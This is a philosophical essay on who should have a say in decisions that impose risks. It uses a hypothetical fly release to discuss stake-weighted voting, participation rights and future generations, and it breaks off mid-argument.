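| Group | Exposed | Benefits | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit growers | Slightly | Yes | Indirectly, through the government that appoints the board |
| Laboratory | Hardly | Yes | Chooses which fly to propose |
| Herb gatherers | Yes | Slightly, from cleaner wells | Indirectly, as a small minority of voters |
| Mainland orchard owners | Hardly | Yes, if the fly crosses | No |
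| Seed farmers | Yes | No | No |
| Islanders not yet born | Yes | Perhaps | No |

*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) applies the method to services that process cryptocurrency transactions outside the main blockchain. It draws attention to two groups. The first is people who decide and benefit without bearing a comparable share of the risk. They have a reason to take too much risk and are harder to hold to account. The laboratory comes close to this position. The second is people who are exposed to the risk but don't benefit and have no part in the decision, which is the seed farmers' situation.

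Douglas and his co-authors use the same roles to compare users and non-users of driverless taxis. The passengers depend on the company that develops the cars, but they chose to ride and can hold the company to account. Pedestrians and other drivers did not choose to be exposed, and only traffic law limits the risks the company may impose on them. They can keep the cars off their roads only by campaigning for a ban. Douglas and his co-authors conclude that the company dominates these people but not its passengers. A passenger who spends an hour in the car may well face more danger than someone who crosses the road in front of it, so the strength of a person's complaint depends on her control over the risk as well as its size.

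Even when it is clear who has which role, the island's government still has to choose what to do. It could give a seed farmer a seat on the board, make the growers deposit money against losses on the mainland, or pay the coast a share of the profits. Only the seat would give the farmers a say, but the deposit might protect them better. It would give the growers a reason to be careful, while one board member out of nine is easy to outvote.

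Deciders do not always need to share the risk, either. A regulator who neither gains from a technology nor faces its dangers can judge between the people who do. The release board would be in this position if its members had no stake in fruit, herbs or onions. Everyone else would then depend on the board's judgement. Douglas and his co-authors think such dependence becomes domination unless known rules and a duty to answer for decisions limit the deciders' power.

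### Voice without a veto

People who can't block a decision may still have a right to influence it. In 2000 the Australian political theorist Robyn Eckersley called for a "democracy of the affected". She argued in a later book that everyone whom an ecological risk might affect should have "some meaningful opportunity to participate or otherwise be represented" in the decisions that create it. This principle covers anyone exposed to the risk, even if it never harms them. Because it allows for representation, it also covers people who can't take part themselves, including those not yet born.

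In *Ecological democracy and the rise and decline of liberal democracy*, Eckersley wants to add this principle to the all-subjected principle, at least where the harm could be serious and irreversible. She would keep existing electorates, because legal systems need boundaries. The islanders would still make their own laws on schools and parking, but they would have to include people on the coast in a decision about releasing a fly that nobody could recall.

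She finds a partial example in the Aarhus Convention of 1998, a treaty on environmental information, public participation and access to the courts. Citizens of any member state can use these rights against any other member state, wherever the problem begins. If the island and the mainland were both members, a seed farmer could request the board's wind studies, take part in its consultation and challenge its procedure in court, but she could not veto the release.

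Eckersley argues that the people who create ecological risks, those who understand them, those who suffer them and the politicians who must answer for them are increasingly separate groups. She favours deliberation, in which people reach decisions by giving one another reasons, partly because it can bring these groups together. A grower who has to persuade a seed farmer, for example, must give reasons beyond his own profit from the fly.

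But discussion also has to end. In *Inclusive Risk Governance*, Renn and Schweizer (2008) divide any decision into inclusion (choosing whom and what to take into account) and closure (settling on a result). Closure becomes harder as a process includes more people and viewpoints. They cite evidence that well-designed participation builds trust, particularly in local disputes where people know one another, but they think trust and agreement are much harder to achieve on complex subjects that cross boundaries, such as biodiversity. They also warn that some participants may benefit if the process collapses. A company that sells insecticide to the growers, for instance, might gain from prolonging the discussion about the fly indefinitely. If the board waited for everyone to agree, each participant would have a veto again, so it needs to set a date on which it will vote whether or not they agree.

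### Limits on what a discussion may decide

Critics of Eckersley replied in the same book that deliberation has benefits but is a poor way to handle grave risks. They object to leaving a severe ecological danger to the arbitrary outcome of a discussion. They argue that giving future people or other absent parties a proxy doesn't solve this, because it has the same weaknesses as ordinary representation. They propose constitutional limits on democratic processes, including deliberative ones.

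The seed farmers have reason to want such limits. Good arguments at a well-run hearing could still convince the board that the fly will never cross the strait, and if the board is wrong, the farmers will lose their living. A constitutional rule might forbid the release of any organism that spreads by itself until someone has tested a way to reverse the release, or require two votes several years apart.

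One objection to limits of this kind is that they take decisions away from voters. Eckersley answers a similar objection from liberal philosophers, who say that ecological democracy writes one idea of the good into the constitution. She replies that existing voting systems aren't neutral either, and that many countries have adopted environmental rights without preventing later generations from revising them. Her emphasis on revision supports the critics' proposal where a decision is irreversible, because later voters can repeal a rule against releasing the fly but can't undo a release.

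The islanders could amend their constitution on their own, so the seed farmers would also need a treaty that set the same limit. The family with insecticide in its well might wait many years for a reversible fly under a strict rule.

### Different attitudes to the same risk

Even a well-designed limit doesn't show how the people at risk feel about it, and they may reasonably feel differently. Jonker imagines someone choking behind a neighbour's locked door. A rescuer could kick the door down or blow it open with explosives, which is easier but has a small chance of burning down the house. Even if the neighbour's expected loss is the same either way, the neighbour may care far more about possibly losing the house than that average suggests. Jonker thinks the rescuer would owe the neighbour an answer that takes this into account.

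The seed farmers could face a similar choice. The plain release gives each farmer a one-in-fifty chance of losing 50,000 units, an expected loss of 1,000. Suppose a line of traps would certainly keep the fly off the mainland but cost each farmer 1,000 units. An analyst who looks only at expected losses would be indifferent. A farmer with no savings would probably want the traps, while a richer neighbour might prefer to take the chance.

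Jonker argues that people have an interest in living according to their own attitudes to risk, as they do in living by their own values. His Participation Principle states that a person has reason to take part in a decision to the extent that the decision imposes some risk on her, her participation is practicable, and it will make the decision properly responsive to her attitude to risk. Other reasons can outweigh this one, so the principle doesn't give her a veto. It also doesn't guarantee that the result will suit her. When one decision applies to people with different attitudes to risk, some of them will have to live with a choice that fits other people's attitudes.

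Jonker gives several reasons to distrust what a board would learn if it tried to save time by surveying the farmers and deciding for them. People who depend on a decision maker may hide their fears. A worker who needs a factory job, for example, may claim not to mind the danger. Attitudes to risk also differ between areas of life, so someone who gambles with money may be cautious about her health. And a decision can change the attitudes it was supposed to respect, as when a farm worker moves to a city and comes to see risk differently.

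Where people can't take part, or their participation would be unreliable, Jonker relies on a rule he calls the Vulnerability Veto. Under this rule, which gives nobody an actual veto, the decision maker should reject an option that imposes more risk on vulnerable people in favour of one that imposes less, other things being equal. Because the traps and the plain release have the same expected cost, the board would have to choose the traps if a failed crop could push the farmers into poverty.

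This protection is weak. If the traps cost each farmer 1,100 units instead of 1,000, other things are no longer equal, and the board may choose the gamble. Jonker says that a decision maker may accept a worse possible result to get a better expected one, and he leaves open how much weight the danger to vulnerable people should have. His rule would therefore protect people least where an option has a large expected benefit and a small chance of catastrophe, which is how supporters of a risky technology usually describe it.

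### Acceptance and acceptability

Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, distinguishes social acceptance of a technology's risks, which is whether people will tolerate them, from ethical acceptability, which depends on the moral reasons for and against imposing them. Policymakers often treat the first as evidence of the second. He argues that officials who study only acceptance can overlook moral problems, particularly with risks that cross borders or last for generations. His main case is a nuclear waste repository shared by several countries. People near the site might agree to it today, but the waste will stay dangerous long after they have died.

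Suppose a poll on the mainland coast finds that 95% of people accept the release. The 10,000 seed farmers are only 0.5% of the coast's two million people, so all of them could still object. The poll also can't include anyone born after it.

Taebi proposes combining polls with ethical analysis, because ethical analyses usually leave out the opinions of the people concerned and so lack facts they need. He would do this through wide reflective equilibrium, a method from Rawls in which people adjust their judgements about particular cases, their moral principles and their background theories until these fit together. Polls and hearings would supply some of the judgements, and ethical analysis would test them.

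This could work well for the seed farmers. Reviewers who noticed that other respondents had outnumbered the farmers in the poll could ask the farmers what they thought of the traps. The reviewers could also notice that the poll left out later generations, but they would have to work out those people's interests themselves, and nobody from those generations could correct them.

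## Votes weighted by what each person stands to lose

In a poll or an ordinary ballot of the mainland coast, a seed farmer who could lose her livelihood would count the same as a clerk who would hardly notice the fly. If votes were weighted by what each person stands to lose, her vote could count as much as those of hundreds of clerks.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argue that people's power over any decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. They measure stakes in terms of a flourishing life, of which money is only a part.

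On this view, equal voting is a special case that suits general elections, where all citizens have roughly equal stakes. Individual liberties are at the other extreme. Only one person has a stake in what she believes, so she should have all the power over it. Local government comes in between, because decisions about a town mostly matter to the people who live there. Fung and Gray quote Dahl's count of 1,467 separate political entities in the New York metropolitan region, which he attributed partly to the same tendency. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also think proportionality calls for some kind of world government, since many issues now have worldwide consequences.

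The proposal seems to remove the problem of over-inclusion. A person with no stake has a vote of weight zero, so the official can leave the emigrant on her register, and the port's coin tossers can no longer overturn the valley's decision. Someone with a tiny stake has a tiny vote, so the official doesn't need to draw a line between who is in and who is out, and a small mistake about one person's stake makes only a small difference. But small mistakes can add up if she makes the same one about millions of people.

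### Why the weighted winner has the larger total

Suppose the release board can only approve or refuse the release, and the same people will exist either way. Let *r* be a person's welfare if the board approves and *k* be her welfare if it refuses. She votes for the option that is better for her, and her vote is weighted by the difference between *r* and *k*.

1. Everyone who gains from the release votes for it with weight *r* − *k*.
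2. Everyone who loses from it votes against it with weight *k* − *r*.
3. The release wins if the gainers' weights add up to more than the losers' weights.
4. Subtracting the losers' total from both sides turns this into a single condition: *r* − *k*, added up over everybody, is greater than zero. People who neither gain nor lose contribute nothing.
5. That is the same as saying that the sum of everyone's *r* is greater than the sum of everyone's *k*.

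The release therefore wins exactly when it produces more total welfare than a refusal, and the vote is tied only if the totals are equal. The table gives an example with one herb gatherer and two gardeners.

| Person | Welfare if refused | Welfare if released | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herb gatherer | 12 | 3 | 9 against |
| First gardener | 10 | 13 | 3 for |
| Second gardener | 10 | 13 | 3 for |
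| Total | 32 | 29 | 9 against, 6 for |

With equal votes, the gardeners would win two to one and total welfare would fall by three units. If the votes are weighted, the gatherer wins by three votes, one for each unit of welfare saved by the refusal.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general result that can favour people who are badly off. Before calculating the weights, they adjust everyone's welfare so that an extra unit counts for less the better off a person already is. If the adjustment is a square root, a rise from 1 unit to 4 counts as 1, while a rise from 100 to 103 counts as about 0.15. The option with the larger total of adjusted welfare then wins.

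With three or more options, ordinary majority rule can produce a cycle in which voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no option beats both of the others. Weighting votes by stakes prevents this because it ranks the options by a single total. However, the official must work out new weights for each pair of options. A seed farmer may have a great deal at stake in the choice between a release and a refusal, but almost nothing in the choice between a release in May and one in June.

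All this gives a planner who wants to maximise welfare a reason to weight votes. Katharina Berndt Rasmussen, in an essay in Bowman's collection, looks for a reason that would also persuade a self-interested voter. She starts from a 1969 result by the political scientist Douglas Rae. Rae imagined someone choosing a voting rule without knowing what issues will come up or which side she will be on. If she wants to get her way as often as possible, she can do no better than simple majority rule. Berndt Rasmussen changes one assumption, so that the person cares more about winning when she has more at stake. Rae's argument then counts units of stake instead of voters, and so favours weighting votes by stake.

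That is a good reason to accept weighting for a long series of unknown decisions. It doesn't apply to a seed farmer who faces a single release and already knows the other side has more at stake. Berndt Rasmussen grants that such a person has a self-interested reason to oppose the rule.

### What the official would have to know

The derivation assumes that one person's gain and another person's loss can be measured on the same scale. It also assumes that the official knows the size of each stake, that everyone with a stake votes, and that people know which option is better for them. Berndt Rasmussen says that a planner who could assign all the weights correctly is highly idealised.

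If the official asks people how much they have at stake, they have an incentive to exaggerate. A farmer who expects to lose 1,000 units can claim 5,000 and multiply her votes by five. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that once the weights are fixed, weighted voting is no easier to manipulate than ordinary majority rule. In a choice between two options, nobody gains by voting for the one she likes less.

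Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even an official who knew all the stakes would need a vote, because a stake shows how much a choice matters to someone but not which option she prefers. A town council may know that market day matters most to stallholders, for example, without knowing whether they would rather trade on Friday or Saturday. This argument works less well for the fly, because an official who puts a seed farmer's expected loss at 1,000 units already knows how the farmer will vote and could add up the gains and losses without a ballot. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also value voting because it recognises people as agents who run their own lives, and this reason would still apply.

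### A new weight for each decision, or one vote to divide

In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (2020), Angell and Huseby defend weighting as a way to protect personal autonomy, meaning people's control over their own lives. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who wants it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals would lose two to one if votes were equal. Making votes proportional to stakes would let all three pass, so each person would get what matters most to her.

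Under Angell and Huseby's rule of independent proportionality, a person's weight in one decision doesn't depend on how much say she has in others. Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), in *Double Voting*, reject this independence. They ask why a dual citizen may vote in two countries when nobody may vote twice in the same election, and conclude that everyone's votes should give them equal power over the world. A person with interests in several places would split one vote among those places. Angell and Huseby call this an equal quantum of voting power.

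Suppose a woman owns one orchard on the island and another on the mainland. The island is voting on the fly and the mainland on a dam, and she has 6 units at stake in each vote. A herb gatherer has 4 units at stake in the vote on the fly and none in the vote on the dam. Nobody else has a stake in the fly.

| Rule | Orchard owner's vote on the fly | Gatherer's vote on the fly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
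| Independent proportionality | 6 | 4 | Release |
| Equal quantum | ½ | 1 | No release |

The orchard owner loses under the equal quantum because she must save half her vote for the dam. Goodin and Tanasoca think this is right, since she would otherwise have more power over the world than the gatherer. Angell and Huseby reply that her say over the dam takes nothing from the gatherer, because the dam doesn't affect him or her. They object that the equal quantum treats votes as valuable in themselves, when votes matter only because they give people some control over their lives.

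They support this with the case of Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Each falls in love with an Australian, which gives them the same interest in Australia's border rules. France is more powerful than Sweden, so Albert's French vote already gives him more influence over the world than Brita has. To equalize their influence, Albert's vote in Australia would have to count for less than hers, which does seem unfair to him because he has just as much at stake there.

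Under independent proportionality, a person who owns property in twenty places might have a substantial vote in all of them. Goodin and Tanasoca object that giving more votes to people with more material interests contradicts democratic equality. Angell and Huseby answer that a large sum of money need not be a large interest. A billionaire may care less about losing a factory than a few poor families care about losing the land they live off. They also think an increase in autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They concede that some rich people would still sometimes have more influence than some poor people.

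Their answer is fairly convincing for a single decision, but it requires the official to compare the billionaire's loss with the families'. If she measures the losses in money because that is easier, the rich will get the extra votes after all. If everyone had an equal quantum of votes, she wouldn't need to compare losses, since people would decide where to use their own votes. Angell and Huseby set this advantage aside because Goodin and Tanasoca were describing an ideal, but it would matter a good deal to a real electoral office.

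### A thousand islanders and a hundred million mainlanders

The effects of the fly might also spread far beyond the coast. Suppose that 1,000 islanders each expect to lose 1 unit if the board approves the release, while each of the 100 million people on the mainland expects to gain 0.0001 units from slightly cheaper fruit. Nobody else gains or loses anything. If a unit is worth $30,000 to everyone, an islander loses $30,000 and a mainlander gains $3. The table compares equal votes, weighted votes, and a threshold that gives a vote only to people with at least 0.01 units at stake.

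| Rule | Islanders' votes | Mainlanders' votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes for everyone affected | 1,000 | 100,000,000 | Release, by 100,000 to one |
| Votes weighted by stake | 1,000 | 10,000 | Release, by ten to one |
| Votes only for stakes of 0.01 or more | 1,000 | 0 | No release |

The equal quantum could produce either of the first two results. If the release were the only matter put to a vote, everyone would use their whole vote on it, as under equal voting. If people could also vote on many other matters, and everyone had the same total at stake across all of them, each mainlander would use only a small fraction of her vote on the fly, and the mainland would again win by ten to one.

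Equal voting agrees with weighted voting here only by luck. If each mainlander gained just a millionth of a unit, or three cents, the mainland would gain 100 units in total and the islanders would still lose 1,000. The release would make things worse overall, but it would still win an equal vote by 100,000 to one.

The threshold is appealing because it seems wrong for someone to lose $30,000 so that strangers can each save $3. But it also excludes people whose stakes fall just below it, however many of them there are. If each mainlander stood to gain 0.0099 units, or $297, the mainland would have no vote despite having 990,000 units at stake.

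As with Arrhenius's hair spray example, the outcome under a threshold depends on whether people vote on decisions separately or together. Imagine 10,000 projects like the release, each of which takes 1 unit from each of a different thousand people and gives every mainlander 0.0001. If people vote on the projects one at a time, the mainlanders never get a vote and every project fails. Ten million people each avoid losing a unit, but 100 million mainlanders each miss out on gaining one. If people vote on all 10,000 projects together, every mainlander's stake is far above the threshold, and the projects pass.

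Weighted voting avoids both problems because it adds up the weights. For the same reason, it can't protect a small group from a large enough majority. If each islander stood to lose 100 units instead of 1, a little over a billion mainlanders gaining $3 each would still outvote them. Giving priority to the badly off only raises the number of people needed to outvote them. If the islanders' original losses of 1 unit each counted ten times over, 100 million mainlanders would tie with them and a few more would win. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's method allows any finite degree of priority, but a large enough population can always outweigh it.

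Angell and Huseby argue that taking away some people's votes to give others more autonomy would be wrong, because people's equal moral worth forbids sacrificing the vital interests of some to benefit others, except in extreme cases. They apply this constraint to who gets a vote, but it seems to apply just as well to what a vote may approve. Extending it this way could help protect the islanders, who could otherwise be ruined even if they kept their votes.

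Whether many tiny gains should outweigh a few grave losses depends partly on whether money can make up for the losses. The mainland gains 10,000 units in total and the islanders lose 1,000, so a tenth of the mainland's gain, or thirty cents per mainlander, would cover the islanders' loss in full. Collecting thirty cents from each person might cost more than it raised, but the mainland government could pay the whole $30 million out of taxes. The weighted result seems right if the islanders actually receive the money. Otherwise, a thousand people bear all the losses while everyone else benefits.

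If the islanders stood to lose their lives or an irreplaceable place, no payment could compensate them. A limit on what the board may approve would then protect them better than a threshold for voting. The mainlanders would keep their small votes on other questions about the fly, such as when and where to release it, but no majority could impose that loss on the islanders. The limit would also have to cover risks, because weighted voting treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 units the same as a certain loss of 1.

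The weighted result also depends on turnout, and few people go out to vote over $3. If fewer than a tenth of the mainlanders voted, the islanders would win, even though the release produces more total welfare. Brighouse and Fleurbaey worry that abstention can leave important interests under-represented, but they point out that it sometimes helps under equal voting, since a 40% minority with a great deal at stake can win if enough of the indifferent majority stays home. In the island case, though, equal votes would give the islanders only a tie even if all but one in 100,000 mainlanders stayed home.

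### Unequal votes and equal citizens

In the vote about the fly, each islander's vote would count as much as 10,000 mainlanders' votes. Many democrats would object to this weighting whatever the result. The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny hold that members of a just society relate to one another as equals, and that this requires everyone who has a say to have an equal say. A person whose vote counts double seems to have power over her neighbours.

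Unequal votes have a bad history, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey think equal respect sometimes requires them, because an equal vote on a matter with very unequal stakes puts some people under the control of others who hardly care about it. They reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give extra votes to educated people, who he thought understood the issues better and could judge more impartially. They argue that knowledge doesn't give anyone a right to represent other people's interests, and that experts should gain influence by persuading voters.

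Bengtson (2020), in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, argues that weighting votes by stakes need not make people unequal, whereas extra votes for white people plainly would. Stakes vary by decision, so a person whose vote counts for more on one decision may have a vote that counts for less on another. That makes it hard to see a heavier vote as a mark of rank. This argument is weaker if the same people always have more at stake, as large landowners might if stakes were measured in money.

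Bengtson and Nielsen (2025) raise a different difficulty in *Having enough of a say*. They call political influence a positional good, meaning that its value to a person depends on how much other people have. Suppose two selfish people vote on how to divide a cake, and one has 51% of the votes. The other has 49%, but she would be no worse off with 1%, because she is outvoted either way. Bengtson and Nielsen conclude that anyone with less than an equal say may in effect have no say. They add that giving some people two votes and others one easily conveys that those with one vote are lesser citizens.

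Their argument shows that a small share of the votes can be worthless, but equal votes don't guarantee a useful share either. With equal votes, the 1,000 islanders would have about 0.001% of the total. With weighted votes they would have about 9%, which could decide the result if the mainlanders disagreed among themselves. Weighting is therefore more likely to give a real say to a small group with a great deal to lose.

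Defenders of weighting can also ask what is wrong with a small departure from equality. *One person, one vote and the importance of baseline* (2022) imagines a country where everyone has one vote except the worst-off person, who has two. The usual arguments for democracy appeal to self-government, equal relations and the protection of people's interests. They count strongly against a king who decides everything, but the paper argues that none of them shows why this country must take the extra vote away. This suggests that votes don't always have to be equal. It gives much less support to a scheme in which one person's vote weighs as much as 10,000 others, because the effect on everyone else's influence would not be negligible.

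### Who sets the weights

An islander who accepts all this might still ask who decided that a mainlander's gain is worth 0.0001 units. The two sides would tie if the gain were 0.00001 units, or thirty cents each. If the official puts the gain at $3 when it is really twenty cents, she reverses the result even if everyone votes honestly. No survey is likely to measure the benefit of cheaper fruit that precisely. The official has as much power when she estimates risk. If she puts the chance that the fly will cross the strait at one in 500 instead of one in 50, each seed farmer's vote falls from 1,000 to 100.

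She would also need a view about what makes a life go well. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would take this view from a theory of social justice. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice, and that weights based on one theory would settle the disagreement before anyone voted. They also claim that under this scheme, someone whom a decision barely affects could have a larger stake than someone whose whole life depends on it, merely because he is slightly worse off. The formula in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem doesn't generally have that effect, because it starts from how much the decision would change a person's position. But the objection about disagreement is sound, and it also applies to Angell and Huseby's own rule, because someone must still judge how much a lost orchard matters to its owner's autonomy and whose autonomy needs the most help.

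Brighouse and Fleurbaey's partial answer is that every election already uses unequal weights. Residents usually have a weight of one and outsiders a weight of zero, and somebody had to choose those numbers too. An official who gives the seed farmer no vote has in effect set her stake at zero. Still, hardly anyone can check a weight of 0.0001 the way anyone can check whether a person is on a list of residents.

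Cruder weights would be easier to check. For competence to vote, Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow only distinctions that officials can defend in public, such as a minimum age. The release board could treat stakes similarly by sorting people into a few broad classes, based on occupation and where they live, and publishing the classes before the vote. This would make it harder to favour particular people. But the board would still have to choose a weight for the class containing 100 million mainlanders, and that choice could decide the vote.

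Voters could also set their own weights. Berndt Rasmussen mentions storable votes, which people can save for the decisions they care about most. Nobody would have to measure a seed farmer's loss, because she would show how much it matters to her by giving up votes on other decisions. But this works only if she has other votes to give up. The release board decides only one question, and a mainland farmer has no regular vote on the island.

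Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, considers keeping votes equal and asking voters to do the weighing themselves. Each citizen would first make a claim based on her own interests, then judge everyone's claims, weighing each by how much the decision affects the person making it. No official would set the weights, but the islanders would depend on the conscience and attention of 100 million people. Those people would also have to decide for themselves whether tiny gains add up. An islander who thought they did would have to vote for a release that would cost her $30,000.

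## Whether future people have a claim to be included, and who would vote for them

To weight a person's vote by what they stand to lose, an official has to compare how they would fare under each option. The official can do this, at least roughly, for a mainland seed farmer, who will exist whatever the release board decides. The comparison is harder for an islander born long after the vote, because the board's decision may determine whether she is born.

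### A life that depends on the decision

Suppose the board approves the release, the fly disappears, and fruit becomes so profitable that packing stations open along the north shore. Over the next two centuries, wild plants that relied on the fly die out, the hillsides they held together wash away, and farming becomes harder. Nora is born on the island at the end of that time. Her life is worth living, but it is harder than life on the island would have been if the board had refused. Two of her ancestors met at a packing station. If the board had refused, they would not have met, and Nora would never have existed. So she can't complain that the release left her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

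This is the non-identity problem. A choice that changes who is born seems to leave none of those people worse off than they would otherwise have been. Even if the same couples marry, a change in their routines alters when they conceive, and a child conceived in a different month would be a different person. The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought it plausible that, three centuries after a community chose between two major policies, nobody living there would have been born had it chosen the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* presents the problem as a puzzle because people also tend to believe that a bad act must be bad for someone.

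The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007), uses the problem to defend the all-affected principle. The principle would be impossible to satisfy if political decisions affected people who can't take part in them. He argues that major decisions do not affect distant future people, in the ordinary sense of the word. A decision could affect people who would exist either way, but after a few generations there are hardly any such people. Nora and her contemporaries would not exist without the decision. The people who would have lived in their place never exist, so nothing can affect them. On this view, the board does not breach the principle by leaving Nora out.

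Tännsjö's critics object that people who live near badly buried nuclear waste, whoever they turn out to be, will share an interest in not being exposed to it. He answers that if their lives are worth living, each of them must be glad of the policy that led to her existence, and that a group can hardly have an interest that none of its members has. He still thinks burying the waste badly would be wrong, but for an impersonal reason, such as that the world would contain less well-being than it could have. Parfit also turned to an impersonal principle of beneficence, as Woollard explains in *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?* On this view, the board would have duties about the island's future, including a duty not to ruin it, but nobody in that future would have a claim to a say.

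This conclusion doesn't cover everyone who will be alive later. A child who is four on the day of the vote exists whatever the board decides, and may well be alive in sixty years. Delayed dangers are also a difficulty for Tännsjö. He concedes that someone who hides a can of poisoned food could harm a person who finds it generations later, but he thinks such cases matter little in politics. A drum of waste in a remote valley is similar, since it may affect very little until it leaks. Over several centuries, though, even small changes in the lives of the people who buried it would probably alter who was born, so this exception is more secure for harms that occur within decades than for those that occur after millennia.

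### Claims that don't require being worse off

Nora might have a complaint that doesn't compare her life with any alternative. *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that people who don't exist yet have no rights now but will have them once they are born, and that those future rights give the living duties today. The essay treats non-identity as a harder problem than non-existence, but not an unsolvable one. If everyone has a right to safe water and waste from the laboratory poisons Nora's well, the people who buried the waste have violated her right, even if she would not have existed without the laboratory.

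Violating that right can still wrong Nora even if she would gladly give it up in exchange for being alive. Nobody offered her the exchange, and a person can be glad of something that wronged her. If the police wrongly jail a man, he may meet his closest friend in prison and be glad, on balance, that he went, but the police still violated his rights.

Another reply is that causing someone to exist below a certain minimum level harms her, a view Tännsjö mentions and attributes to the philosopher Lukas Meyer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* similarly describes a generation as imposing on later ones a risk that their options will shrink to an "inadequate range". If the minimum is 50 units of welfare and Nora lives at 40, she has a complaint even though no better life was open to her. But if islanders two centuries from now would live at 60 after a release,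 and different islanders would live at 90 after a refusal, nobody has a complaint because nobody falls below the minimum. This test gives distant people a claim only where the danger is grave, which is probably where they most need one.

The board could also reserve a seat for a proxy who speaks for whoever lives in the valley in two hundred years, much as a building code protects whoever occupies a house. In *Representing Future Generations*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2010) points out that ordinary representation assumes identifiable constituents. He thinks we need to represent "something like the value of human flourishing in the future". A proxy for that value would be more like an advocate for a cause than a member of parliament. There may be good reasons to give such a proxy a seat, but they would no longer come from the all-affected principle.

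A different argument, from *Why Democrats Should Be Committed to Future Generations*, is that if democracy involves taking turns at ruling and being ruled, democrats owe later generations a fair turn. Every generation of islanders so far has been able to choose to keep the fly. If the present one wipes it out, no later generation will have that choice. This complaint doesn't depend on comparing Nora's welfare with anyone else's.

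Lagerspetz would exclude future people for another reason. He thinks the all-affected principle concerns people who can act politically, and that nobody takes part in a decision merely because someone else speaks for her interests. In his view, a spokesperson for the unborn might make decisions morally better, but the unborn have no right to one. He seems right about participation, but this leaves open whether the living could owe Nora a weaker kind of say, such as a hearing for someone who defends her right to safe water.

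The appeals to rights and to a minimum level are an adequate answer to Tännsjö when a decision could poison wells or make land uninhabitable, but they are much weaker for ordinary choices about how prosperous the island should be.

### Laws that later people can repeal

A claim based on being bound by a decision doesn't depend on comparisons of welfare. On the all-subjected principle, an islander born in sixty years seemed to have a better claim to a say over a lasting parking regulation than over the release. Ludvig Beckman denies that she has a claim even over the regulation. He argues that no law applies to future people unless they affirm it, since they are free to change it (quoted in Gosseries 2021, *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*).

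Gosseries reaches a similar conclusion by comparing time with space. A state can punish someone for what she did abroad when she comes home, or seize a house she owns in its territory. But legislators can't travel forward in time to punish someone who breaks their old law, nor can she travel back to face them. He imagines an Armenian law of 2021 that orders commemorations in 2115 and 2215. If the Armenians of 2114 repeal it, nobody from 2021 can stop them. He thinks ruling requires enforcement, so "bequeathing rules" to later people is not ruling them.

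But later people may be subject to earlier ones to some degree when later officials treat old rules, especially constitutions, as binding. Suppose today's islanders decide that only a nine-tenths majority may change their constitution, and two centuries later judges enforce this rule against an eight-tenths majority. The judges chose to follow the old text, but the people they overrule are still bound by a decision made two centuries earlier.

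Even so, the principle leaves out physical effects that outlast any repeal, such as buried waste or the loss of the fly. Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, argues that imposing burdens on people is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing them. In his view, governing people requires actual authority over them, which the living are unlikely ever to have over future people. He had argued in *Power and future people's freedom* (2016) that emitting greenhouse gases does not dominate the people it later hurts.

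A German case shows that a law may have permanent effects even if parliament can repeal it. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court found that the country's climate law violated fundamental rights, because the emissions it allowed until 2030 left too few options for reducing them afterwards. A later parliament could change the law but could not undo the emissions. Gosseries leaves open whether the ruling implies that the living can rule the future. The people who brought the case were alive and could go to court.

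Gosseries also argues that a theory can give future people no say and still require a great deal for them as a matter of justice. The all-subjected principle therefore doesn't permit harming Nora, but the living still judge what justice requires of them.

### Leaving it to living voters

Tännsjö would let living people vote on decisions that concern the future, but he wants them to look for the morally right answer instead of voting for their own interests. He appeals to a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, which shows that if voters judge independently and are each more likely than not to be right, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than that of a smaller one. For example, if each of 101 voters has a 55% chance of being right, their majority is right about 84% of the time.

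The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and a larger group does even worse. Thompson gives several reasons to fear this in decisions about the future. People prefer early benefits to late ones, officials want results before they leave office, and there are enough older voters to win laws that favour them. Other systems may be no better. According to the Blog of the APA, democracies provide better for future generations than autocracies do in forest preservation, public finances and early childhood education. But if most voters lean towards the present, adding more of them won't correct the error, and there is a case for making someone responsible for the interests of future people.

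### A guardian angel for every possible person

In 1983, the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren proposed reserving seats in legislatures for representatives of later generations. Arrhenius, in his essay in Bowman's collection, asks what would follow if such representatives did their job perfectly. He gives each possible future person a "guardian angel" who votes for whatever is best for that person. He intends this as an ideal to reason about, not a design for a parliament.

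An angel whose charge would exist under both options only has to compare two lives. If her charge would exist under just one, she must know whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. Suppose that it can. Arrhenius's argument then extends the result that stake-weighted voting maximises welfare in a fixed population. It keeps the weighted votes of the living and adds three steps:

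1. Each possible future person, and each living person who can't vote, has an angel whose vote has the weight of that person's stake.
2. If a person exists under only one option, her stake is the size of her welfare there. Never existing therefore counts as zero.
3. Every angel votes for the option that is better for her charge, and so for a life worth living and against a life worse than none.

Someone who would have a welfare of 90 under one option and never exist under the other adds 90 votes to the first option and 90 units to its total welfare. Someone who would have a welfare of −20 adds 20 votes against the option in which she is born and takes 20 units from its total. Each person's votes therefore equal her contribution to the difference between the totals, so the option with more total welfare wins. Total utilitarianism ranks options the same way, since it says that the best outcome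 is the one with the largest sum of welfare, however many people share it.

Suppose the islanders must choose between two plans that would lead to populations of different sizes. Only people already alive would exist under both plans.

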